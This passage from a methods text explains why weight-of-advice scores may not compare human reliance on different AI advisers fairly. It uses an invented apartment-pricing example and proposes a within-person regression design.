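The data roughly fit the formulas. When people saw advice from only one AI, the pooled weight was 0.65 for enterprise AI and 0.55 for personal AI. Based on these weights, the formulas predict 0.46 and 0.30 when people see both. The actual weights were 0.37 and 0.28, so people kept more weight on their own forecasts than predicted. Chance or the choice of forecasting problems could explain the difference.

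The definition of reliance can change when several AIs give advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made 50 predictions with advice from one AI or from a panel. If the AIs on a panel disagreed, the researchers counted following the majority as reliance. Someone who always followed the same member of the panel would therefore appear to rely on AI less whenever the others outvoted it, so that person's score can't be compared directly with the score of someone who had only one AI.

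Equal scores can come from very different situations, even when people use one AI at a time and the formula is the same. In this invented example, the same people price apartments worth about $1 million with help from each of two AIs in turn, and give each AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Neither the people nor the AIs are biased.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Person's typical error | $200,000 | $200,000 |
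| System's typical error | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Correlation between their errors | 0 | 0.5 |
| Typical advice gap | $361,000 | $173,000 |
| WOA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimal weight | 0.31 | 1 |
| Typical change in the person's price | $180,000 | $87,000 |

People rely too much on System A and too little on System B, and A changes their prices by twice as much as B does. The equal WOA scores don't show that people think equally well of the two systems either. If the curve that Schultze and colleagues found for human advice applies here, people with the same opinion of both systems would have a WOA about 0.04 higher for A, because the gaps between A's advice and their initial prices are closer to the size that gets the most weight. A WOA of 0.5 for both would therefore suggest a slightly higher opinion of B, but the difference would be much smaller than is justified by B's accuracy.

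Before treating two WOAs as comparable measures of trust, researchers need to make the following equal or include them in the statistical model:

- how accurate people are without the AI, and how confident they are
- how far the advice usually is from their initial estimates
- what people have read or seen about the AI's accuracy
- whether the advice is one number, and whether anyone else gives advice
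- the order of the questions and the rules for small gaps and extreme values
- what people are trying to achieve and what they earn for it

To judge whether people gave each AI's advice the right weight, researchers also need to know how accurate the AI is and how much its errors overlap with people's own.

The simplest approach is to give the same people both AIs on the same cases, in random order, and to present some identical advice under both names. Researchers can then extend the regression for estimating weights:

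weight = β₀ + β₁ × system + β₂ × gap + uᵢ + sᵢ × system

where system is 0 for one AI and 1 for the other. β₁ is the average difference between the AIs at the same gap, uᵢ is how far person i's weight for the first AI tends to differ from the average, and sᵢ is how far her own difference between the AIs departs from β₁. If sᵢ varies little compared with uᵢ, people mostly keep their rank order. To test whether trust spreads, the researchers would randomly choose who sees the first AI succeed and who sees it fail before anyone uses the second. To test whether WOA has the same meaning for both, they would vary each AI's stated accuracy and compare how much the weights change.
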